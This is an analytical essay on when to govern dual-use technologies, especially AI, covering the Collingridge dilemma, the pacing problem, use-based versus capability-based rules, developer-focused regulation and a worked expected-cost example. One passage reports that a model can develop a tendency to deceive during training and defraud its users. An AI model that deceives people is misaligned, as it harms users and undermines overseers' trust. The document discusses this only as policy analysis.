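# Dual-use technologies and the timing of governance: present uses, future capabilities and why action waits

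## What dual use means and why rules are hard to time

A dual-use technology can serve two different kinds of ends, and the term has two senses. In trade and arms control, the ends are civilian and military. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the European Union's official summary of its export rules, defines dual-use items as items, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes. For example, a navigation unit that steers a ferry can also steer a missile. In the life sciences, the ends are benefit and harm, and the harm need not be military. The World Health Organization's guidance note *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) uses the term in this sense. An experiment that shows which mutations help a virus spread may help vaccine makers prepare for it, but may also help someone who wants to start an epidemic.

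The two senses often overlap, but not always. A field hospital is military and beneficial, while a swindler who imitates a relative's voice on the telephone does harm with a civilian tool. Both senses appear in AI policy. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines the civilian and military uses of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on vast amounts of data and then adapted to many tasks. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help medics sort casualties on a battlefield, and one tuned for commercial logistics could plan an army's supplies. Because switching between these uses is so easy, Hickey argues, governments will struggle to tell how other governments intend to use such a model.

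### Capability, use and four stages

A capability is what a technology can do, whether or not anyone is doing it. A use-based rule applies to a particular application, such as screening job applicants or choosing a military target. A capability-based rule applies to a system, material or experiment because of what it could do, whatever its intended use.

EU export law controls some exports because of what the item can do and others because of how it will be used. Exporters need a licence for anything on a list that includes nuclear materials, lasers and some computers, even if the intended use is harmless. They also need one for unlisted dual-use items intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The two approaches overlap in practice, because even for a listed item the exporter must tell officials who the end user is and what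 the item is for, and the intended use affects whether officials grant the licence.

Arguments about when to regulate a technology often confuse four stages: someone predicts a capability from theory or a trend, someone demonstrates it, people put it to use, and the use causes harm. A critic who calls a danger speculative may mean that nobody has shown the capability is possible or that nobody has died from it yet, and these are very different objections.

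A rule can attach to any of the four. Suppose engineers predict that a computer will soon be able to make a working door key from a photograph of one lying on a café table, though nobody has done it yet. A legislature could already require any laboratory that tries it to warn lock makers before publishing. Once a laboratory has made such a key and opened a door with it, the legislature could require everyone who owns the software, including honest locksmiths, to hold a licence. Both rules are capability-based. When locksmiths start selling these keys to people who have locked themselves out, a use-based rule becomes possible, such as requiring proof of address before each sale. After the first burglary, a court could make the burglar, or a locksmith who skipped the check, pay for the loss. This last rule needs no forecast, but it protects the first victim only to the extent that the prospect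 of paying made the locksmith careful beforehand.

Real technologies do not always pass through the stages in order or in public. A government may demonstrate a weapon in secret, and everyone else will go on treating it as a prediction. Outsiders respond to a visible capability, one demonstrated well enough to convince them that it exists. Hickey divides the making of AI foundation models into inputs, capabilities, use cases and deployment, and warns that these often run in parallel, because developers go on adjusting a model after its release. A model already in wide use can therefore gain an ability that nobody has yet demonstrated or even predicted.

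### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why timing is hard comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know the harm is coming and be able to change the technology to prevent it, but that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

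Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but on Collingridge's account nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the trouble with lead in petrol or the changes in social life. Those effects are now well known, but the car is very hard to change. The philosopher Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates the argument as a formal dilemma. A society can try to control a technology by predicting its consequences, which fails because the predictions are unreliable (the information problem), or it can react to the consequences as they appear, which fails because the technology has become rigid (the power problem).

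Collingridge explained the rigidity of mature technologies partly by entrenchment: technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. A car that used a different fuel, for example, would need different refineries and filling stations. People become entrenched too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, stresses the groups that form around a technology and gain an interest in its continuing. Rivalry can add to the rigidity. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, develop Collingridge's point that competitors, whether firms or states, may put all their effort into perfecting one version of a technology and stop looking at alternatives. Shen makes a similar argument about AI in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, which is that governments competing for advantage let their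 rivalry shape how they judge risk, and that the restrictions they impose on one another make it harder to learn from each other's regulation.

Many readers overlook the remedy Collingridge proposed for the dilemma, which was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and did not involve better forecasting. Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people make progress by finding and correcting their errors, and concluded that people make decisions about a new technology in ignorance. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they undo it. Collingridge treated preferring such decisions as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

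Genus and Stirling draw several practical rules from Collingridge's work, and complain that scholars cite his dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of it. Many small units are better than a few very large ones. When the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, options with low fixed costs are safer because less money is lost if the choice turns out badly. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure are all warning signs, which Collingridge found in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

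Collingridge also described a trap for forecasters, the "hedging circle". Energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build extra capacity as a precaution. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. People who argued for smaller plants or for saving energy then seem to have been wrong, even though the extra capacity helped create the demand.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility costs money, because a system of small units gives up economies of scale and somebody has to pay for monitoring. Croy's main objection is that if nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it or judged whether the expense was worthwhile. Developers deciding how much to spend on making a technology easy to correct have to predict, at least roughly, how bad the mistakes will be. The objection seems right,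 and Croy offers a modest answer, which is that knowledge comes in degrees. The effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. While knowledge is scarce, it makes sense to develop several alternatives and ensure that some of them are easy to correct. As knowledge grows, the case for one path over another can become stronger.

Experience since 1980 also counts against the strongest form of the dilemma, in which control always comes too early or too late. According to the UCLA article, a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. Chemists already understand how the gases from a new engine behave, for example, so regulators need not wait to learn what those gases do. Scientific research is an exception for a different reason. Its dangers may be very poorly understood, but control over it is strong because it depends heavily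 on public funders and researchers form small, closely connected networks. The article's hard cases include versatile capabilities whose effects depend on how people use them. Controlling the technology itself may then be misplaced, while controlling behaviour means monitoring a great many people and may conflict with their liberties.

That last group includes much of what people call dual use, and the car is an imperfect guide to it. The car already existed while its harms were unknown, whereas the harm from a possible weapon is often easy to imagine, and the doubt is over whether the capability will arrive, when, and who will have it. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) note in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. His early moment for the car was 1908, when cars had been on sale for about twenty years. In terms of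 the four stages, people were already using the capability by then, but some of the hardest questions about dual-use technology arise when the capability is only a prediction. The information problem is worse at that point, though the power problem may be much milder because there are no customers yet and perhaps no industry.

### The pacing problem

A related complaint, known as the pacing problem, is that technology changes faster than law. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) cites the writer Larry Downes's 2009 formula that technology changes exponentially, while legal systems change incrementally. Exponential change is a generalisation that will not fit every technology, but the slowness of law is easier to illustrate. By the time a US appeals court ruled in 2001 on how Microsoft had treated its competitors some six years earlier, the products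 and the market had changed.

Slow courts are only part of the problem. The 2011 chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* also points to gridlocked legislatures and regulators whose procedures have become rigid. It says that some technologies end up under rules that no longer fit them, and others under no meaningful oversight. In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), Andrew Askland compares a regulation to a snapshot of a moving object. Lawmakers who want to protect privacy, for example, describe current data practices, but companies then change those practices and the wording no longer covers them.

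Pacing and Collingridge's dilemma are better treated as separate problems because they call for different remedies, although Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, treats pacing as another description of the dilemma. Faster procedure would help with pacing, since even a parliament with perfect foresight might take ten years to agree on a bill. But a parliament that could pass a law overnight would still have faced Collingridge's dilemma in 1908, because it would not have known what to write about cars.

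One common response to the pacing problem is to write "technology-neutral" rules, which govern the use and effects of technologies without singling out any particular one. Such rules should last longer than rules written for current products, but good drafting may matter less than its advocates hope. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in AI policy over two rounds in 2024. The panel broadly agreed that whether AI regulation stays up to date will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical detail. The panel was small and had very few members from industry.

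### Two positions on timing

Acting early and acting late both have drawbacks, which Winickoff (2023) compared in a presentation on the work of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Governments that act early may not see the full consequences of a technology, may write misguided rules and may hold back useful innovation. Governments that act late may find the technology so entrenched that changing course is slow and expensive, or that a remedy comes too late. People who agree on all these drawbacks still disagree about what to do.

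On one view, AI policy should focus on how people and organisations use AI now, for instance in hiring or policing. Lawmakers would wait for evidence before regulating capabilities that nobody has demonstrated.

The opposing view is that some rules must come before the capability they govern, because the first use may do irreversible harm or because the technology will be impossible to control by then. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* takes a broad form of this view, urging governments to address problems early and build the capacity to shape innovation over the longer term. People who hold this view need not want to regulate everything early, and most would also keep rules on present uses.

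Seven cases test the two positions: nuclear fission, genetic research, laser and autonomous weapons, mirror bacteria, the EU's AI Act, California's bills on the most capable AI models, and a US order of June 2026 against two such models. They include early action, late action and action that governments began and then abandoned. The mixture is deliberate, because a list of only warnings that came true, or only false alarms, would bias the test towards one position.

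## The argument for governing what AI is used for now

People who want AI policy to concentrate on present uses have different reasons for wanting this. Some think forecasts of what AI will be able to do are too poor to legislate on. Others think the forecasts, whether or not they are accurate, draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Investors and some engineers argue that the law has always punished the misuse of a tool and left the tool alone. Some people also worry, more generally, that rules written early cause harm themselves. Any one of these arguments could be wrong without the others being wrong, and people who share the conclusion may still want different laws. An investor in AI companies and a critic of military AI, for example, may both call talk of future catastrophe a distraction but disagree about almost every law either proposes.

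### Forecasts too weak to guide policy

Philosophers had this argument about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, before they had it about AI. Some of nanotechnology's promoters expected it to lengthen life indefinitely and connect brains to machines. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) complained that ethicists had begun debating these futures as if they had already arrived. Their arguments began with an "if" about something that might conceivably be possible, moved to a "then" that needed attention at once, and dropped the "if" along the way. For example, if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like killing, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

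Nordmann also thought this habit shifted the burden of proof. People who wanted action on global warming had to show that the warming was real, and they did so without assuming any new invention. Enthusiasts for future technologies instead asked doubters to prove that the technology would not come. Nordmann criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others. Bostrom had written in 2006 that nobody could safely assume human-level AI would not exist in 2050, and that it was therefore important to consider that it might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann called the prospect incredible. Twenty years later the largest AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Bostrom's advice looks sensible. Nordmann was right that being unable to rule something out is poor evidence for it, but a ban on discussing incredible futures depends on judging correctly which futures are incredible.

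Another of Nordmann's examples had a more mixed outcome. The draft minutes of a workshop noted that paralysed patients could spell out words through a link between brain and computer at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. At that rate of progress, they might reach the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann thought there was no real trend to extrapolate. Patients had not reached that speed by 2020, but in 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported an implant that let a patient who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, against roughly 160 in ordinary conversation.

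Nordmann did allow for reasonable extrapolation. His test was whether a vision of the future is the justification for research that somebody is paying for today. If it is, people can question the research now without first deciding how likely it is to succeed. Advanced AI easily passes this test, since companies are spending billions of dollars on it.

Nordmann's critics went further and argued that speculation was never the real problem. Ethicists who waited for a technology to become likely would have nothing to tell scientists who were deciding what to work on. A bad enough outcome can also be worth preparing for even when it is improbable, which is why people insure their houses. Grunwald, a scholar of technology assessment, takes a middle position and accepts speculation if people make clear what knowledge, if any, supports it. That seems a good standard for a legislature too, which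 could fairly ask a forecaster which steps of a scenario are based on experiments and which are imagined.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument about AI itself in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They admit that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of a threat to human survival, it may be too late, but they point out that governments have to set priorities and do not spend much on the risk of alien invasion. An insurer can price the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. There are no past cases and no theory from which to calculate the probability of human extinction through AI, so experts' percentages for it are personal judgements written as numbers.

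Defenders of forecasting answer that officials who refuse to state a probability still act on one, because doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small enough. This is a fair point, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. More important for dual-use policy, extinction is unusually hard to forecast. It is much easier to estimate whether next year's models will be able to find flaws in banking software, because the question is narrower and forecasters can work from what last year's models could do. An argument against forecasts of extinction may therefore barely apply to forecasts of specific capabilities.

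Narayanan and Kapoor give a broader reason for doubting sudden catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" refers to how quickly AI affects society, not how important it is. In slides on the thesis, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: the invention of a method, such as a large language model; innovation, which turns the method into products, such as a code editor; and the diffusion of those products through society. Diffusion takes time because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to rearrange their work. Society therefore has some warning before a striking new capability takes effect.

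This argument is much less persuasive about criminals than about hospitals. A hospital has to retrain its staff before a better diagnostic model changes much, but a criminal gang can immediately use a tool that finds software flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor addressed a similar objection in their May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The objection came from a writer who accepted that AI's economic effects so far looked normal, but feared that it would quickly become dangerous in one field after another, starting with computer security and biology. That writer thought the danger justified "extraordinary" measures, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want governments to use ordinary policymaking to build resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse.

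The same essay discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a difficulty for their case, because a remedy that governments keep declining to pay for gives little protection. Building defences against attacks that have not happened yet also means acting before the harm occurs. By 2026, then, Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing against only one kind of preparation, in which the state decides in advance what a company may release.

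*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns against overreacting to news, even when the news favours its own view. It doubts the judgement of people who came round to that view because OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed them, since one product should not change anyone's view of AI's whole trajectory. That is sound advice, although several years of surprising results in a row are a different kind of evidence from one release.

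### Present harms and the competition for attention

Nordmann also called ethical concern a scarce resource, which people should not squander on remote futures while real problems go unaddressed. This argument applies whether or not the forecasts are correct. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, says that focusing on controlling AI systems that do not exist yet puts intervention "way off on the horizon". Meanwhile, existing systems may reinforce biases in their training data or leak private information.

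Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) make this argument about weapons in *Mind the Gap*. They write that most discussion of the dual use of foundation models has concerned whether AI could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Armed forces were already using other kinds of AI for surveillance and choosing targets. Their main examples are three systems that Israel used in Gaza. According to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Gospel proposed buildings to strike, Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy signalled when those people had gone home. Israel's military has disputed this account, describing Lavender as a database that analysts use to cross-check intelligence. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that all three systems relied on personal data, made error-prone predictions and helped cause a great many civilian deaths.

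None of the three systems is a foundation model, as Khlaaf and colleagues say. They treat the systems as a precedent and connect them to foundation models through sales pitches. One was a proposal that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers recognise conditions on a battlefield. In another, the contractor Primer Technologies advertised a platform that would write targeting reports from publicly available information. These pitches are stronger evidence of what companies hope to sell than of what soldiers are doing with foundation models, so part of this case about present uses is also a forecast.

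The paper is more convincing about the rules. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), a cutoff known as a compute threshold. Almost no model at the time reached it, and the order would not have covered a targeting tool built on a smaller model. The order also did not address the personal information that developers collect from the web and data brokers to train their models. Attackers can sometimes recover this information by querying a finished model, so a hostile government might use a commercial product to learn about the people in its training data.

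The proposed remedies are to keep personal data out of training, to trace every component of a military system back to its source, and perhaps to keep military AI entirely separate from commercial models. A ban on personal data in training is a capability-based rule, because it would cover even a model that nobody had ever used for targeting. People who care most about present harm therefore don't have to favor use-based rules.

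Khlaaf and colleagues show that the rules had a gap, but it is harder to say whether fear of biological or nuclear weapons caused it. Governments have their own reasons for being lenient with their armed forces, and the paper leaves open whether policymakers overlooked military surveillance or chose to ignore it.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) try to test the distraction argument one premise at a time. As they reconstruct it, the argument claims that talk of existential risk, which they take to mean the risk of human extinction, has four effects: it raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. A further premise is that these effects draw effort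 away from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Most of the links are weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains the growth better than fear of extinction does. Executives in many industries influenced policy long before anyone worried about superintelligence. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and the 2023 executive order covered bias and fraud as well as weapons. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or rose as talk of extinction grew. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support the distraction argument, although they accept that some trade-offs are possible.

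An employee of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, co-wrote the paper. Much of its evidence consists of single examples. The reasoning also has a gap, because interest in AI ethics could rise every year and still be lower than it would have been without the competition. Even though the bill was vetoed, legislators and their staff had already spent months on it.

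The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a more direct test, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate social problems or a benefit, and then said how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with.

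This is good evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to public opinion. It provides little evidence about the version that matters most to Khlaaf and colleagues, which concerns how institutions use limited time and money. Survey respondents can be very worried about everything at once, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of days for hearings, and a charitable foundation cannot give the same money to two research groups. Finding distraction there would require counting hearings and grants over several years and working out what would otherwise have happened, which is much harder than showing people headlines.

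Even when time and money are limited, some of the same work may serve both concerns. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) gives the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This can reveal both abusive output, a present problem, and dangerous knowledge that might matter more in a later model. The paper adds that AI regulation has too little political support for its supporters to fight one another. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) questions the division between present and future harms, suggesting that existing AI could already be making large disasters more likely, for example by contributing to an arms race between states. If that is right, some work on present harms also addresses future ones, but an official who can fill only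 one post must still choose between an expert on hiring algorithms and an expert on viruses.

### Punishing the act and leaving the tool alone

Perault (2025) makes the legal argument in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* by comparing AI to a hammer. If someone attacks a neighbour with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not tell factories how to make hammers. Similarly, Perault argues, laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair trading already apply to people who use AI to break them. If those laws are failing, Perault wants governments to train prosecutors and help agencies share information. Perault argues that rules on how to build a model would not change whether a fraudster goes to prison, but would burden start-ups that cannot afford dozens of lawyers. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in such start-ups. The firm's financial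 interest may explain the emphasis on small companies, but it does not make the argument wrong.

In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Ion Stoica (2026), a Berkeley computer scientist who has co-founded several technology companies, compares AI governance with criminal law, which waits for the act even though everyone is capable of crime. The comparison reflects a practical limit of testing, since a general-purpose model may be used for tasks and with tools that did not exist when it was certified, and no examiner can anticipate them all. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related point in a 2024 essay: a model that writes a polite email asking for a payment has no information about whether the sender is an accountant or a thief, because what makes the email harmful lies outside the model.

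Both comparisons leave out much existing law. Legislatures regulate some tools, such as explosives, for what they can do, and Stoica's own examples of well-governed human activity include driving and medicine, which people must qualify for before they take them up. Stoica accepts testing before release as a baseline but objects to making it the centre of the system. A commentary in Lawfare compares AI with aviation, where US officials approve an aeroplane before it flies and further rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers. The argument therefore depends on whether advanced AI is more like a hammer or an aeroplane, and the answer may differ between capabilities.

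Punishment after the event works well when the victim can recover, the police can find the offender and the offender has something to lose. Payment theft usually meets these conditions at least in part, but an engineered epidemic might meet none of them. No court can undo an epidemic, investigators may never learn who began it, and someone willing to start one may not mind dying. Damages would not help much, because no individual could pay them. Making the developer pay would give it a reason to be careful, but Kolt (2024) argues that developers are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm their systems cause, and that competition pushes them to underinvest in safety.

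There may also be no user at fault. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that a tendency to deceive people can develop while a company is training a model, before it has any users. Users would seldom be able to detect this tendency and might be its victims. A law that holds users responsible for what they do with a model does little to help a user whom the model has defrauded.

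### Early rules that misfired

A last argument for waiting is that governments have sometimes written rules too soon. In 1992 the US Congress was worried about digital audio tape, which could make perfect copies of music, even from other copies. The Audio Home Recording Act required manufacturers of digital recorders to block second-generation copies and to pay a royalty on recorders and blank tapes. Digital tape never caught on with ordinary listeners. Copying moved to personal computers, which the Act did not cover, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not cover a portable MP3 player either, because the player took its files from a computer. Congress had correctly predicted that people would copy digital music on a vast scale, but not which machines they would use.

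Controls on encryption are another favourite argument for waiting, but a weaker one than they seem. For much of the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, and American companies sold weakened versions abroad. The government largely gave up the policy after a long dispute, but much software continued to support the weakened versions. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export keys, which were by then easy to break. But the controls had come too late to contain the capability, because strong encryption already existed and foreign programmers could write their own.

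Nuclear power is the most disputed case. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under deep uncertainty, acknowledges that calls for rules on speculative AI risks loosely resemble earlier calls to regulate nuclear energy, perhaps too heavily. Critics of the American rules say that increasingly strict safety requirements made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have. Others attribute the rising cost to poor construction management, high interest rates and slowing demand for electricity. Collingridge blamed the technology's inflexibility. The rules probably account for some of the cost, but how much remains unsettled.

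Three stories cannot show how often early rules fail, because critics remember the failures, while a rule that prevented an accident leaves nothing to write about. The stories do show that the mistakes were specific. The 1992 Act described a device in detail, and the device went out of fashion. Compute thresholds could become outdated in the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that these thresholds assume a model's ability depends mainly on the computing used to train it. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, which did better on many problems when it had more computing time to think about its answer. The later o3-mini, a small model that was probably below the usual threshold, matched o1 in mathematics and coding.

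Rules about uses can misfire just as badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm, because it affects who sees the advertisement. A firm that used a chatbot to help write the job description might have faced the same duty. Only a handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose models, but millions of firms might use one. A use-based rule can therefore cost far more in total than a rule for those few developers, even though each duty looks modest.

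The cost argument therefore supports cheap, correctable rules more than late ones. *Radical Optionality* argues that, because nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do, governments should start building the expertise and institutions to respond to a broad range of outcomes. Hiring specialists who turn out to have little to do wastes their salaries, but that is a smaller mistake than requiring an industry to install the wrong circuit.

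### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, instead of regulating models or uses. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Companies change more slowly than models do, and legislators can understand a company's budget without knowing how models are trained.

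US officials approve medicines one at a time, which makes sense because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight by managing itself badly, so officials supervise the bank itself. On one view, AI developers are more like banks. They keep changing their systems after release, and some of the worst failures would not result from the properties of any one model. For example, a rival state might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.

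The lighter duties would require a company to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and on how it had looked for them. The heaviest would require licences and constant inspections, like those nuclear power plants face. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between these, and say they might disagree with each other about the details.

The proposal answers the argument about weak forecasts better than most, because a duty to report produces knowledge without requiring legislators to have it already. It also spares small companies the costs. But it is still early action, since it aims to learn about dangerous capabilities before they do harm, and people who think such dangers are a distraction will object to it for the same reason. It is also not meant for narrow systems such as facial recognition, so it would leave much of the surveillance and targeting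 discussed in *Mind the Gap* to other laws.

A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle that, since banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one. They are less confident about what happens if dangerous capabilities become cheap. A rule for companies that spend $1 billion a year would not cover a small laboratory that can spend far less to build a model capable of helping with a biological weapon. Governments might then consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such limits would harm personal liberty, doubt they would work without close cooperation between states, and admit they have no very good answer.

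## The argument for acting before a capability exists

If a dangerous capability becomes cheap to acquire, governments may have only harsh options left, such as deciding who may own a powerful computer. This is one of the main reasons to act sooner, while milder measures are still available and nobody's business depends on the capability. People who make this argument disagree about what acting means. It could mean a ban, a duty to report test results, or hiring forty engineers who understand the technology, which is much easier to justify than a ban.

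### Anticipation, prediction and precaution

The political scientist David Guston did much to develop anticipatory governance through work on nanotechnology that began at Arizona State University in the mid-2000s. Guston defined it as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three parts. Foresight means working through several plausible futures and asking what each would demand. Public engagement means finding out what people outside the field want before a product exists. In 2008, for example, citizen panels at six places in the United States spent a month discussing technologies for enhancing human abilities, many of which did not exist yet. Integration brings social scientists into laboratories to ask researchers, while the choice is still open, why they prefer one material or method to another.

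Acting before a capability exists does not require a correct forecast. Guston thought of anticipation as closer to exercise or rehearsal than to forecasting. It can be useful even if a different future happens, just as a fire drill is useful even if the real fire starts on a different floor.

The OECD has turned similar ideas into five elements for governments, and its *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* applies them to AI. Guiding values are principles, such as fairness and privacy, that countries agree on early. Strategic intelligence means watching for weak signals, for instance by keeping a public record of AI incidents. Stakeholder engagement should happen while the people consulted can still change the outcome. Agile regulation includes "sandboxes", in which a company tries out a product under temporary legal permission while regulators learn from it. The fifth element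 is international co-operation. The list is sensible but undemanding. A government could do something under all five headings and still have nobody able to test a new model, and the list includes no criterion for when governments should move from watching a technology to restricting it.

The precautionary principle addresses that last problem because it concerns how much proof a government needs before it restricts something. Governments adopted a weak form of it in the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference, agreeing that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form requires developers to show that an activity is safe before they proceed.

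In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock reject the strong form of the precautionary principle. Every revolutionary technology carries some risk, they argue, so the principle would forbid advanced AI for the foreseeable future, whatever people lost as a result. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the related objection that the strong form can also forbid the precaution itself, since banning a medicine or a power source may kill people too. The European Union's version avoids this by weighing the drawbacks of acting against those of not acting.

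Some scholars defend a stricter rule for catastrophes alone, arguing that if human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that advanced AI might also prevent extinction, for instance by stopping a pandemic, so the possible benefit is infinite too. They are right that the calculation then settles nothing. This is a reason to stop using infinite values, but it does not weaken the ordinary case for insuring against a large but unlikely loss.

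### Three premises

The case for early action depends on some harms, such as epidemics, being irreversible. Mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make, might spread through the environment permanently. Harms from software can be irreversible too. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, no court can retrieve every copy. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model can postpone the release, but this only helps if the weights haven't already been stolen. Many harms from AI, including most fraud, are at least partly reversible, so irreversibility is not a reason to hurry in those cases.

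Institutions also take years to build. A government that wants to test AI models needs specialists, secure computers and the legal power to access the models. Winter and Bullock note that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, and that the US Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrates how slowly politics responds to AI by comparing legislatures to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Governments can act quickly in an emergency, as they did when they bought and approved vaccines within a year in 2020, but those vaccines came from research programmes, trial networks and regulators that already existed.

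The most disputed premise is that warning may come late. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on an index combining many capability tests rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. A test also gives no further warning once scores near its ceiling, so somebody has to keep funding harder ones. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a well-known examination, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. The practical ceiling is about 93%, because roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

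Yet developers sometimes detect dangerous capabilities before release. In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model could discover thousands of unknown flaws in software, and it held the model back. Anthropic learned of the danger in time to act, but it knew before anyone else did. *Radical Optionality* points out that a developer could probably have legally released a similar model without telling anyone.

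### An illustration with numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether a warning arrives in time. Suppose a new technology has a 0.1 probability of causing a harm that costs 1,000, in arbitrary units. Protective measures cost 20 and avert 60% of the harm. A government can take them now or wait. Let q be the probability that, if the harm is coming, a warning arrives in time to take them.

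Acting now costs 20 whether or not harm is coming, plus a one-in-ten chance of 400 in harm that the action doesn't prevent, so its expected cost is 20 + 0.1 × 400 = 60. Waiting costs nothing in the nine cases out of ten where no harm is coming. If harm is coming and the government gets a timely warning, it pays 20 and loses 400, a total of 420. Without a warning, it loses the full 1,000. If q is the probability of a timely warning when harm is coming, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × [420q + 1,000(1 − q)] = 100 − 58q. The two options cost the same when q is 40/58, or about 0.69, and acting now is better when q is lower. With an even chance of warning, for example, waiting has an expected cost of 71.

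If spending 2 on monitoring raised q from 0.5 to 0.8, the total would be 2 + 100 − 58 × 0.8 = 55.6, which is better than acting now and much better than waiting without monitoring.

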